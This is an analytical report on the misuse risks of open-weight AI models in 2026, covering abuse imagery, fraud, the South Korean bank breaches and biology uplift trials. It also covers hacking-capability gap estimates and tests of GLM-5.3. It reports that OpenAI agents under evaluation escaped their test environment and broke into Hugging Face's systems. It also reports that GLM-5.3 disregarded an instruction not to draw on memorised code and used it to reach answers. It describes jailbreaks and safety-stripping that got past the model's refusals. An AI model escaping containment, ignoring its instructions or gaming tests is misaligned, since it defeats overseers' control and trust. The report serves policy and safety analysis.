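Hunter fears that an altered model's praise could draw an isolated person further toward violence, but this is a forecast. It could happen even if the model gave no useful technical advice, so tests of a model's knowledge would not detect this risk. Closed chatbots can have the same effect, and some parents say chatbots encouraged their children to harm themselves. The main difference is that the developer of a closed chatbot can correct it for all users, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

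### Sexual abuse imagery

The strongest evidence of real harm from open-weight models concerns abuse imagery. Kapoor and colleagues had found real victims by early 2024, and NTIA reached a similar conclusion that July. The evidence is stronger than for other misuses partly because the images themselves cause harm, whereas a plan for an attack hurts nobody until someone carries it out. A fake sexual image of a real child harms that child as soon as it circulates, and possessing it is a crime in many countries.

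The models involved are mostly image generators rather than chatbots like those in NCITE's demonstrations. Many open-weight image generators have no refusal training to remove. People instead add abilities by fine-tuning them on pictures of a particular person or on sexual material. In May 2024, for example, the US Justice Department announced charges against a Wisconsin man accused of using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, to make thousands of sexual images of children. The growth in abliterated models, which are mainly language models, is therefore a poor guide to how much abuse imagery people are making.

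Closed models contribute to the problem too. NPR reported that people had used popular chatbots to generate abuse imagery despite their guardrails.

The stories that the altered Gemma 3 wrote for the Financial Times were text produced in a test. They show that stripping a language model can remove its refusals on this subject, but not how many people use altered models to write such material.

### Fraud

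Alice's researchers found a user on a cybercrime forum asking how to get around an AI model's guardrails to make scam calls. Another user recommended the removal tool that the Financial Times tested. This exchange is better evidence than a forecast because it shows would-be criminals discussing safety-stripped models with each other. NPR, which reported the exchange, did not say whether the first user took the advice or defrauded anyone.

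Safety-stripped models may matter less for fraud than for other misuses, since much of the work in fraud looks innocent. A phishing email can read like an ordinary letter from a bank, and any competent model will write one if the request doesn't mention the purpose. Stripping is more useful when the request reveals the crime, as with the credit card code in the Financial Times test. The newspaper did not report whether that code worked.

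State-backed hackers also use AI to deceive people. The South Korean security company Genians examined attacks it linked to the North Korean group Kimsuky and found bait documents about finance and cryptocurrency that it judged to be AI-generated. It also found signs that the group had used and experimented with language models on its own machines. This does not mean that the group altered the models, since it would have had little reason to do so to write a convincing business document.

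### Cyberattack: the South Korean bank breaches

The Chinese spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 involved a jailbroken closed model. In autumn 2026, a series of breaches in South Korea involved open-weight models, and some American politicians soon cited the breaches as a warning about such models.

The breaches came to light on September 30. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) describes them as the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. The number of victims grew as companies checked their systems. On October 14 the Financial Services Commission, South Korea's financial regulator, counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The records included names, contact details and national identity numbers. The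 regulator had found no evidence that the breaches exposed card or account numbers, although some early reports said the attacker had also taken credit card information.

The number of affected customers varied greatly by bank. Shinhan Bank said about 25,000 customers were affected, some of whom had their incomes and loan limits exposed. KB Kookmin reported 119 affected customers and Hana 89 (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). The much smaller Yegaram Savings Bank reported about 40,000 (Coker, 2026, *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*).

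Most of what the public knows about the AI models comes from servers that the attacker carelessly left open to the internet. CrowdStrike, an American security company, described them in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published on October 7. The servers held records of AI sessions and settings for ARTEX, a program that uses AI to search networks for weaknesses and break in. A Chinese engineer had published ARTEX earlier in the year for research and testing. The program has no language model of its own and uses whichever outside model the user connects, as Reuters explained in a story carried in Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026).

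The attacker mainly connected ARTEX to DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. They also used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and xAI's closed model Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to the Yonhap story in The Korea Times, *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). Headlines that named Claude may have been misleading, because Claude Code can run on another company's model. Reuters reported that the attacker asked Claude where criminals sell stolen Korean data, but it is unclear which model answered or how much Anthropic's models contributed to the break-ins.

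The attacker probably did not run a safety-stripped copy of a DeepSeek model, though they could have done so because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) relays a passage saying that CrowdStrike thought the attacker had reached DeepSeek through a company that resells access to AI models. A customer of such a service normally gets an ordinary model running on someone else's machines. The Reuters and Yonhap stories do not mention altered weights. The attacker left behind a Chinese-language prompt telling a model how to test a network for weaknesses. The prompt may have made the work look legitimate, but nobody has reported whether any of the models refused a request.

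Investigators had not confirmed who was responsible. CrowdStrike had moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker motivated by money. Its main clue to their identity was a résumé that the attacker had asked an AI tool to write. The résumé gave an age of 26, but the attacker had earlier entered a birth date that would have made them 19. Police were still considering whether an individual or a group was responsible, and the regulator was investigating whether the same hackers had carried out all the breaches.

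CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told reporters that AI had let one person attack many targets very quickly. President Lee Jae Myung went further, saying that AI now let people hack easily without specialised skills. The breaches support Meyers's point better than Lee's, because nobody knows how skilled the attacker was. It is also unclear how many firms the attacker would have breached without AI. The regulator had inspected 555 financial firms by October 8 and found security deficiencies at 130 of them, including missing software updates and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring. Some of these weaknesses would also have exposed firms to a hacker using older tools.

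South Korean officials focused mostly on the banks' defences. The regulator planned to hold chief executives and boards more accountable for security. Its chairman admitted that the government's early response had been inadequate, and said it was considering looser rules on separating banks' internal networks from the internet, so that banks could use outside AI services to find weaknesses sooner.

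The U.S. House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee cited the breaches in their November 2026 report on Chinese AI models. They called the case "an early warning" and wrote that an attacker had breached several of South Korea's largest banks within days, using an open-source Chinese tool and a DeepSeek model. Their account matches the Korean and wire reporting, but its placement is misleading. It comes directly after a warning that people can strip the safeguards from a powerful model made by Z.ai (which the committees call Zhipu, its other name) for a few thousand dollars in computing. A reader could easily conclude that the bank attacker had also stripped a model's safeguards, but the available evidence suggests otherwise.

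Stricter rules for hosting companies and resellers might stop an attacker who uses a hosted model, but not one who runs a stripped copy at home.

ARTEX has also proved hard to withdraw. After CrowdStrike's report, its developer stopped updating it and closed its source code, but English and Korean versions made from the earlier code remained available. In late October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described a separate spying campaign that combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model.

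South Korean financial firms already had trouble identifying their attackers before AI agents appeared. The attacker remains unidentified in 16 of 18 suspected overseas attacks since 2024, according to The Korea Herald's *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026). Investigators who can't identify an attacker usually have little chance of learning whether the attacker used an AI model, let alone whether its weights had been altered.

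### Biological and chemical weapons

Neither NPR nor the Financial Times reported a biological or chemical attack in which anyone had used a safety-stripped model. The evidence on these weapons comes from tests of what models write and from a few controlled trials of what people can do with a model's help. The trials in the table all studied biology and compared people who had AI models and the internet with people who had only the internet.

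| Trial | Participants | Task | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic laboratory pilot, 2024 | 8 people | Basic laboratory procedures | A version of Claude | No sign of uplift |
| Anthropic planning trials, reported September 2025 | Number not given in the text | Up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon | Claude 4 models with safeguards removed | Much higher scores with AI, and substantially fewer critical failures |
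| Active Site laboratory trial, June to August 2025 | 153 novices | Five laboratory tasks modelled on producing a virus | Leading closed models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers off | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |

All of these models were closed, and their developers let testers use them with fewer safeguards. The results are still relevant to open-weight models because they show what a person might gain from a similarly capable model that did not refuse.

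Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the first two trials. Biodefence experts graded the written plans against a detailed list of the steps needed to acquire a weapon. A critical failure in such a test is a mistake serious enough to make a plan fail. Participants did best with Claude Opus 4, then the company's most capable model. A 2023 experiment with a similar design had found no significant difference.

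The planning result is useful evidence of progress, but it is hard for outsiders to judge without knowing the number of participants, and Anthropic was testing its own product. The laboratory pilot is even less conclusive because it had only eight participants. Its most interesting finding was that everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Scientists usually gain "tacit" knowledge from practice, such as recognising by eye when a reaction is ready. Anthropic thought that lacking this knowledge might be less of a barrier for novices than many people had assumed, though the procedures in the pilot were fairly basic.

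Anthropic was then helping to sponsor a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This appears to be the trial that Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran with some of the funding coming from the Forum. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) calls it the largest and longest trial of its kind.

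### The Active Site trial

The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and 81% were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to the group with AI and 76 to the group without. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how to do it. Staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

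The tasks covered stages of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The first task was to measure liquids accurately. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus that researchers commonly use to deliver genes. The final task was to measure genetic material. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5 after its release in August.

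Only 4 people in the AI group and 5 in the internet group completed all three core tasks, the main measure the researchers had chosen in advance. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the difference could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

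The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and outside forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. If AI doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, about 12% of the AI group would be expected to finish, compared with 6.6% of the other group. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a difference that size. The main result is therefore evidence against a very large effect, but it cannot rule out a moderate one.

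Other measures favoured AI slightly. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Participants with AI also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

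Over the eight weeks, participants in the AI group lost confidence that the models were helping, while those in the internet group grew more convinced that models would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. That makes sense for work that people learn partly by watching, and it suggests that a correct written answer is not always enough.

### Why a better plan may not bring success in the laboratory

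The Anthropic and Active Site studies measured different things, so their results do not contradict each other. A model can write much of what the experts grade in a planning trial, but in a laboratory someone has to understand the advice, notice when it is wrong, and carry it out. Hong and colleagues found that models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. An expert might catch such mistakes, but a novice may not know which answers to doubt or what to ask next.

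Success also depends on completing every necessary step. Take a project with three steps, again with invented figures. Without AI, a novice has a 50% chance of completing each of the first two steps and a 10% chance of completing the third. AI raises the chances on the first two to 80% but does nothing for the third:

chance of success without AI = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.5%

chance of success with AI = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 6.4%

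Expert graders reviewing plans for the first two steps would see a large improvement. In a laboratory trial with 77 people in each group, about 2 would finish without AI and 5 with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But the chance of success would have more than doubled, which would matter a great deal if many people were trying. This may be roughly what happened in the Active Site trial, where people with AI made more progress but few in either group finished.

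Computer-based tests have the same limitation as written plans. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, 10 novices without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 with a science background and programming experience did longer computer tasks. Such tests can measure a gain in knowledge or planning, but they don't include hands-on lab work such as keeping cells alive.

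Participants in the laboratory trial also did not have to obtain materials secretly, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, so their work was easier than a real attempt. But they could work on the tasks only during the sessions, whereas a determined group could spend years and recruit someone with training. Many participants made limited use of the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. More skilled users might have gained more, although the trial's heaviest users were no more successful at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

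The age of the models also matters. The newest in the trial came out in August 2025. Anthropic reported that within a year Claude had gone from below expert level to well above it on one test of virology troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues point to newer systems designed for biology that make far fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, one of the tasks on which participants got poor advice. Esvelt's forecast of substantial uplift within one to three years of May 2025 could still come true.

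NPR, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reported that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that holds for biology, people can now download models about as capable as those in the Active Site trial and strip their refusals. The trial suggests that most novices would still fail to complete the laboratory work with such a model. Repeating the trial with current models and enough participants to detect a moderate effect would show whether that is still true.

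## June to September 2026: open-weight models approach the best closed models at hacking

Hacking ability is easier to measure than whether a model can help a novice grow a virus, which takes volunteers, a laboratory and months of work to test. For hacking, testers can connect a model to a simulated network and see how far it gets on its own. In the summer of 2026, AISI and CAISI used such tests to estimate how far open-weight models trailed closed ones. GLM-5.2 was the leading open-weight model in June, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview, the closed model it had held back from general release in April.

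### How AISI measures the capability gap

AISI runs an open-weight model through its tests, looks for a leading closed model that did about as well, and counts the months between their releases:

capability gap = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the closed model it matches

For its July estimate, AISI used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each covering a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen suit a person with a technical background but little security experience, 8 call for an expert with more than ten years of security experience, and the rest fall in between. A model gets five attempts at each task. AISI now has 96 such tasks, but it used an older subset so that it could compare new models with earlier ones.

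The other test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. A model can do well on the narrow tasks and badly here, because this test requires it to sustain a plan over a long period and recover from its mistakes.

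On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best hacking models four months earlier. On the network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before it. AISI's estimated gap of four to seven months comes from these two results. AISI's internal tests had found a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

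DeepSeek's V4-Pro fits the range less well. It trailed by five months on the narrow tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models. Its gap on long attacks was therefore more than seven months.

The open-weight models were much cheaper. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28, so $100 would buy 8 tasks from Opus 4.5 and about 357 from V4-Pro. These costs are based on the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers. Still, a price difference that large matters to an attacker who can afford many failed attempts.

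AISI's simulated networks have no defenders watching for intruders, models face no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers put in the weaknesses that make the attack possible. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than results from the narrow tasks because it has few such networks, and it can't tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or lack of persistence. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

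The measure is also backward-looking. In July it showed that open-weight models had caught up with closed models from February, or from the previous November on longer attacks. AISI said the measure could not show when they would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April that had produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had recorded.

### Why the estimates run from four to eight months

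CAISI measures the gap by combining many tests into a single score. It borrows a method from exam design, item response theory, which gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ:

P(model solves task) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. This lets CAISI compare models that did not all take the same tests. On its published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points above it has odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance.

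By this method, CAISI found in July that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. In May it had estimated that DeepSeek's V4 was about eight months behind overall.

| Tester and month | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 | Overall ability | About 8 months |
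| AISI, July | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network attack | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |

The figures hardly conflict. The eight-month estimate is for a weaker model and a broader set of abilities, and GLM-5.2 also lagged further overall than at hacking. AISI and CAISI both estimated a four-month lag for GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks, where their measurements were roughly comparable.

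Developers' own comparisons can make the gap look even smaller. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written and kept private, so no developer could have trained on the answers.

Measuring the gap in months can also obscure a large difference in ability. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to attack the program. Its score depends on how far it gets, from crashing the program to taking control of it. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% and Mythos Preview at 57.2%, although Mythos Preview was only about two months older. Closed models had improved so fast that spring that a four-month lag left GLM-5.2 with less than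 half the score.

For these comparisons, CAISI switched off the American models' outer filters to measure what the models could do at their best, but ordinary customers get them with the filters on. An attacker without special access might therefore find an open-weight model more useful than a closed one that scores higher.

GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests, but it never refused when CAISI had it build exploits on ten ExploitBench tasks. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, also reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks. Security researchers routinely build exploits for known flaws, and the model's refusals seem to have depended on whether the user stated a criminal purpose.

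### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and promised the weights by July 27. The two governments tested the model together and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23. K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5.

K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the most reliable closed models had completed it in six or seven out of ten. One success in ten runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, but it showed that a model anyone would soon be able to download could complete the attack. The testers concluded that K3 could break into small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to attack.

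K3 did worse at building exploits. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting them, but it did not achieve the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, for any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. The most capable models achieved this for an average of 20.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cited K3's score of zero as a sign that the alarm about open-weight models might exceed the threat. This inference was weak even in August, because one model's score is little evidence of what the next model can do, and the next one had already been announced.

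### Z.ai holds back GLM-5.3 for two weeks

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. The model has the same design and original training as GLM-5.2. All of the improvement came from further training on a larger and more varied set of simulated tasks, some of which rewarded the model for finding security flaws. Z.ai said the model's ability to find and exploit flaws grew faster than expected during this training.

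On CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws in source code, Z.ai reported a score of 84.5%, slightly above the 83.8% it reported for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score but stayed well below the best closed models:

| Model | Score from government testers | Score from Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% and 24% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 32.2% |
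| GLM-5.3 | – | 54.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 76.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 78.0% |

When Z.ai and the government testers scored the same model, their scores were within three points of each other, which is a good reason to take Z.ai's other figures seriously. Those figures put GLM-5.3 close to the best closed model of April and far behind the best ones of the summer. GLM-5.3 was also slower than Mythos 5, completing 130 attack-building tasks in six hours compared with 247 in a timed test reported by journalists Baptista and Chen.

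Z.ai normally publishes a model's weights soon after launch. This time it said it would wait two weeks to test and strengthen the model's security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Until then, only selected security partners could use the full model for cybersecurity work, in controlled settings. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws. WIRED's report, reprinted as *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), said the model could help companies find weaknesses in their own systems more cheaply.

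Open-weight developers had rarely delayed a release because of what a model could do. Z.ai's two-week delay gave partners some time to find and fix flaws, but large organisations often take longer than that to install an update that already exists. Z.ai could also use the time to strengthen the model's refusals, though someone could remove them after the release.

While Z.ai was still delaying the release of the main model's weights, it published those of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. Anthropic later found that this version could also build serious attacks.

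On August 17, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He linked to the announcement of GLM-5.3, a model from OpenAI's competitor Z.ai. A few weeks earlier, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Those were closed models under OpenAI's control. The incident arguably strengthens Brockman's point, since it showed what such skills can do outside a laboratory, but it also shows that keeping a model's weights private doesn't guarantee safety.

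### Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview

Z.ai released the full model's weights at the end of August. On September 17, CAISI published its assessment, which found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking and about four months behind the best American models. Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

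Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview because of Mythos Preview's ability to turn software flaws into the parts of an attack and join those parts together. That ability was a main reason Anthropic restricted the model. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) had explained that it worried the company more than the model's skill at finding flaws.

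The main test gave each model 410 attempts at ExploitBench, apparently ten at each of the 41 flaws. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). Earlier models, including GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.6, had scored around zero, according to Antipov's *Китайцы выложили в открытый доступ карманную фабрику цифрового оружия* (2026). These percentages are lower than the scores in the table above because they count only complete exploits, not partial progress.

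Mythos Preview leads GLM-5.3 by 1.5 percentage points. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from a 3.1-point lead for GLM-5.3 to a 6.1-point lead for Mythos Preview. Two equally good models would show a gap of 1.5 points or more in over half of such comparisons.

The true uncertainty is probably larger. A model that can exploit a particular flaw once will often manage it again, so ten attempts at one flaw carry less information than attempts at ten different flaws. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance:

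variance multiplier = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here *m* is the number of attempts per flaw and *r* is how similar attempts at the same flaw are, from 0 to 1. With ten attempts per flaw and an *r* of 0.5, chosen only for illustration, the multiplier is 5.5, which raises the margin of error on the difference from 4.6 points to about 10.8. Comparing the models flaw by flaw would recover some of the lost precision, because both were tested on the same 41 flaws.

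Even with the larger margin of error, a success rate of 12.2% is clearly above zero, so the results are good evidence that GLM-5.3 can do something earlier open-weight models almost never did. The margin is too wide to show whether Mythos Preview is better at this test or the two models are equal, and the true difference could be substantial in either direction.

A second test, on 100 tasks drawn from open-source software, points the same way but is much weaker evidence than ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of cases and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. According to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), Anthropic saw this as a threshold crossed. But if each model tried each task once, chance alone would produce a difference as large as 4 successes to 0 about 12% of the time.

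ExploitBench uses flaws that are already public, so a model might have learned about some of them in training. Anthropic's researchers therefore also tested GLM-5.3 on a popular browser without telling it where to look. In a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention, it found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's developer. The model couldn't have learned about these flaws in training, but this was a single case with an expert in charge, so it doesn't show how often such attempts would succeed.

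The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a reliable attack. The model worked for eight hours at an estimated cost of $20.40, and the researcher spent about 20 minutes on it. Known flaws are dangerous in the time between a fix's release and its installation. If an attack can be ready within a day, anyone who updates their software once a month is exposed for most of that month.

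The result matters for marginal risk because, before August, no freely downloadable model could build complete browser exploits more than very occasionally. Thinking Machines had claimed that models equivalent to Inkling were already online, but no one could claim this for GLM-5.3.

### What the safeguards were worth

GLM-5.3 refused every direct request from Anthropic to attack a remote system, but Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of trials. The 64% came from a jailbreak, which needs no change to the model, and the 100% from a safety-stripped copy, which carried out every malicious task in the test and had lost almost none of its ability.

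Making that copy took about 2,200 hours of processor time, which Anthropic valued at about $4,400, according to Antipov. Vonk puts the cost at about $1,200. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues had spent less than $200 removing the refusals of the largest Llama 2. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, nearly 11 times as many, and by Anthropic's figure it cost more than 22 times as much to strip. Stripping a very large model therefore costs more, but still far too little to deter a criminal group or a state.

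Running the model is the greater obstacle. GLM-5.3 needs about 750 gigabytes of memory for its weights alone when compressed to one byte per weight, the form in which CAISI ran GLM-5.2. That is too much for a home computer, so it needs a server with several specialised processors, which people can rent by the hour. The rental company could in principle notice or cut off a customer who used the server for attacks. The Flash version, with 320 billion weights, needs less than half as much memory.

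Anthropic reported that the same attacks did not succeed against its safeguarded Claude models. The comparison fairly describes what each company offers the public, but it is uneven as a test of the models themselves, because only Claude has external filters and only GLM-5.3's weights can be edited. A closed developer will always do better on such a test, even against an open-weight developer that has trained its model's refusals just as carefully.

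### Later tests

In October, the security company Irregular tested the released version of GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks modelled on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that this was Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in a closed model with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which suggests a gap of about eight months on long attacks, roughly twice CAISI's estimate. Similarly, GLM-5.2 had lagged further on AISI's simulated network than on short tasks.

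Irregular also found that some tests can overstate how well a model finds real flaws. Its researchers had planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. Remembering the original program makes a planted flaw easier to spot because the altered passage stands out, but it doesn't help in this way with real flaws, which are usually part of the original. Cutting off the model's internet access doesn't solve the problem. Closed models also drew on remembered code, so this may not much affect the gap between them and open-weight models.

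Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach the right answer. This is a concern for defenders who might give the model access to their own systems.

Japan's AI Safety Institute found in an evaluation published on October 30 that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai's own ExploitBench scores show a similar increase. By then, government testers in the United States and Japan, a private security company, a competitor and Z.ai itself had all reported that GLM-5.3 was better at hacking than earlier open-weight models.

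### The argument for giving defenders the same tools

Supporters of open release accept most of these measurements but dispute what follows from them. Finding a flaw is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it, and defenders often have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to the full source code and the power to change it. GLM-5.3's scores somewhat support their case, since it matched the best closed models at finding flaws but was well behind them at turning flaws into attacks. Defenders also build exploits to prove that a flaw is serious, but they can usually fix a flaw without one.

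The security company Aikido, for example, built a tool called Altar on GLM-5.3. Altar lets a business search its code for flaws without sending it to an outside company. Antipov reported that in Aikido's own tests, the full GLM-5.3 found 25 of 32 known flaws in at least one of three runs. A bank or defence contractor that can't share its source code might have no equivalent closed option.

When Hugging Face investigated its break-in, American models declined to help, so the company used GLM-5.2. An investigator has to show a model the attacker's code and ask what it does, which can look much like a request from a criminal. GLM-5.2 was useful because of the loose refusals that testers had criticised. The case is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can block defenders when they need help. It is weaker evidence that the weights had to be public, because a developer could also have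 given verified investigators access to a closed model with fewer restrictions.

Anthropic had tried something like that with Mythos Preview. Through its restricted programme, Project Glasswing, selected defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a model of similar ability. A programme like this can reach large software companies, but a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may never get an invitation. Those defenders get access when the weights come out, at the same time as everyone else.

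Fasano and colleagues acknowledged that GLM-5.3 could help defenders, but judged that its weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious people could do. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but that conflict of interest matters more for this judgment than for the measurements, which CAISI's assessment and Z.ai's own scores largely support. A benchmark can't measure how much attackers gain compared with defenders.

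On October 6, more than a month after the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, and that this weakened the case for banning open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

The next day, CrowdStrike published its account of the South Korean bank breaches, in which the attacker had used GLM-5.3 among other models. Lambert's point still holds in a weaker form, because the attacker relied mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. That model had scored around zero in Anthropic's exploit tests, so the breaches probably did not depend on the new ability Anthropic had measured. But a month without a known attack was never strong evidence, since investigators often take longer than that to discover a break-in.

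Both sides of this argument depend on how quickly people fix the flaws that models find. A defender who uses GLM-5.3 to find a flaw gains nothing until the fix reaches vulnerable machines, and an attacker can use the same model against any machine that hasn't been patched. A writer in Lawfare argued that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their own computer. The writer called keeping dangerous models away from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and wanted governments to put more of their effort into securing public and private computer systems.

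## April to November 2026: the House investigation and the White House's testing policy

On April 23, 2026, the day after NCITE showed House members its altered models, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued a memo about distillation. OSTP accused foreign entities, most of them in China, of deliberately copying American models on an industrial scale through proxy accounts. It said there was "nothing open about supposedly open models" made this way.

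Six days later Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republicans who chaired the House's homeland security and China committees, cited the memo when they opened a joint investigation of American companies that use Chinese models. They finished in November with a report urging limits on Chinese models. During the investigation, the White House completed a framework for testing advanced models, told companies it would not safety-test open-weight ones, and then reportedly planned to include some of them.

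### The first letters

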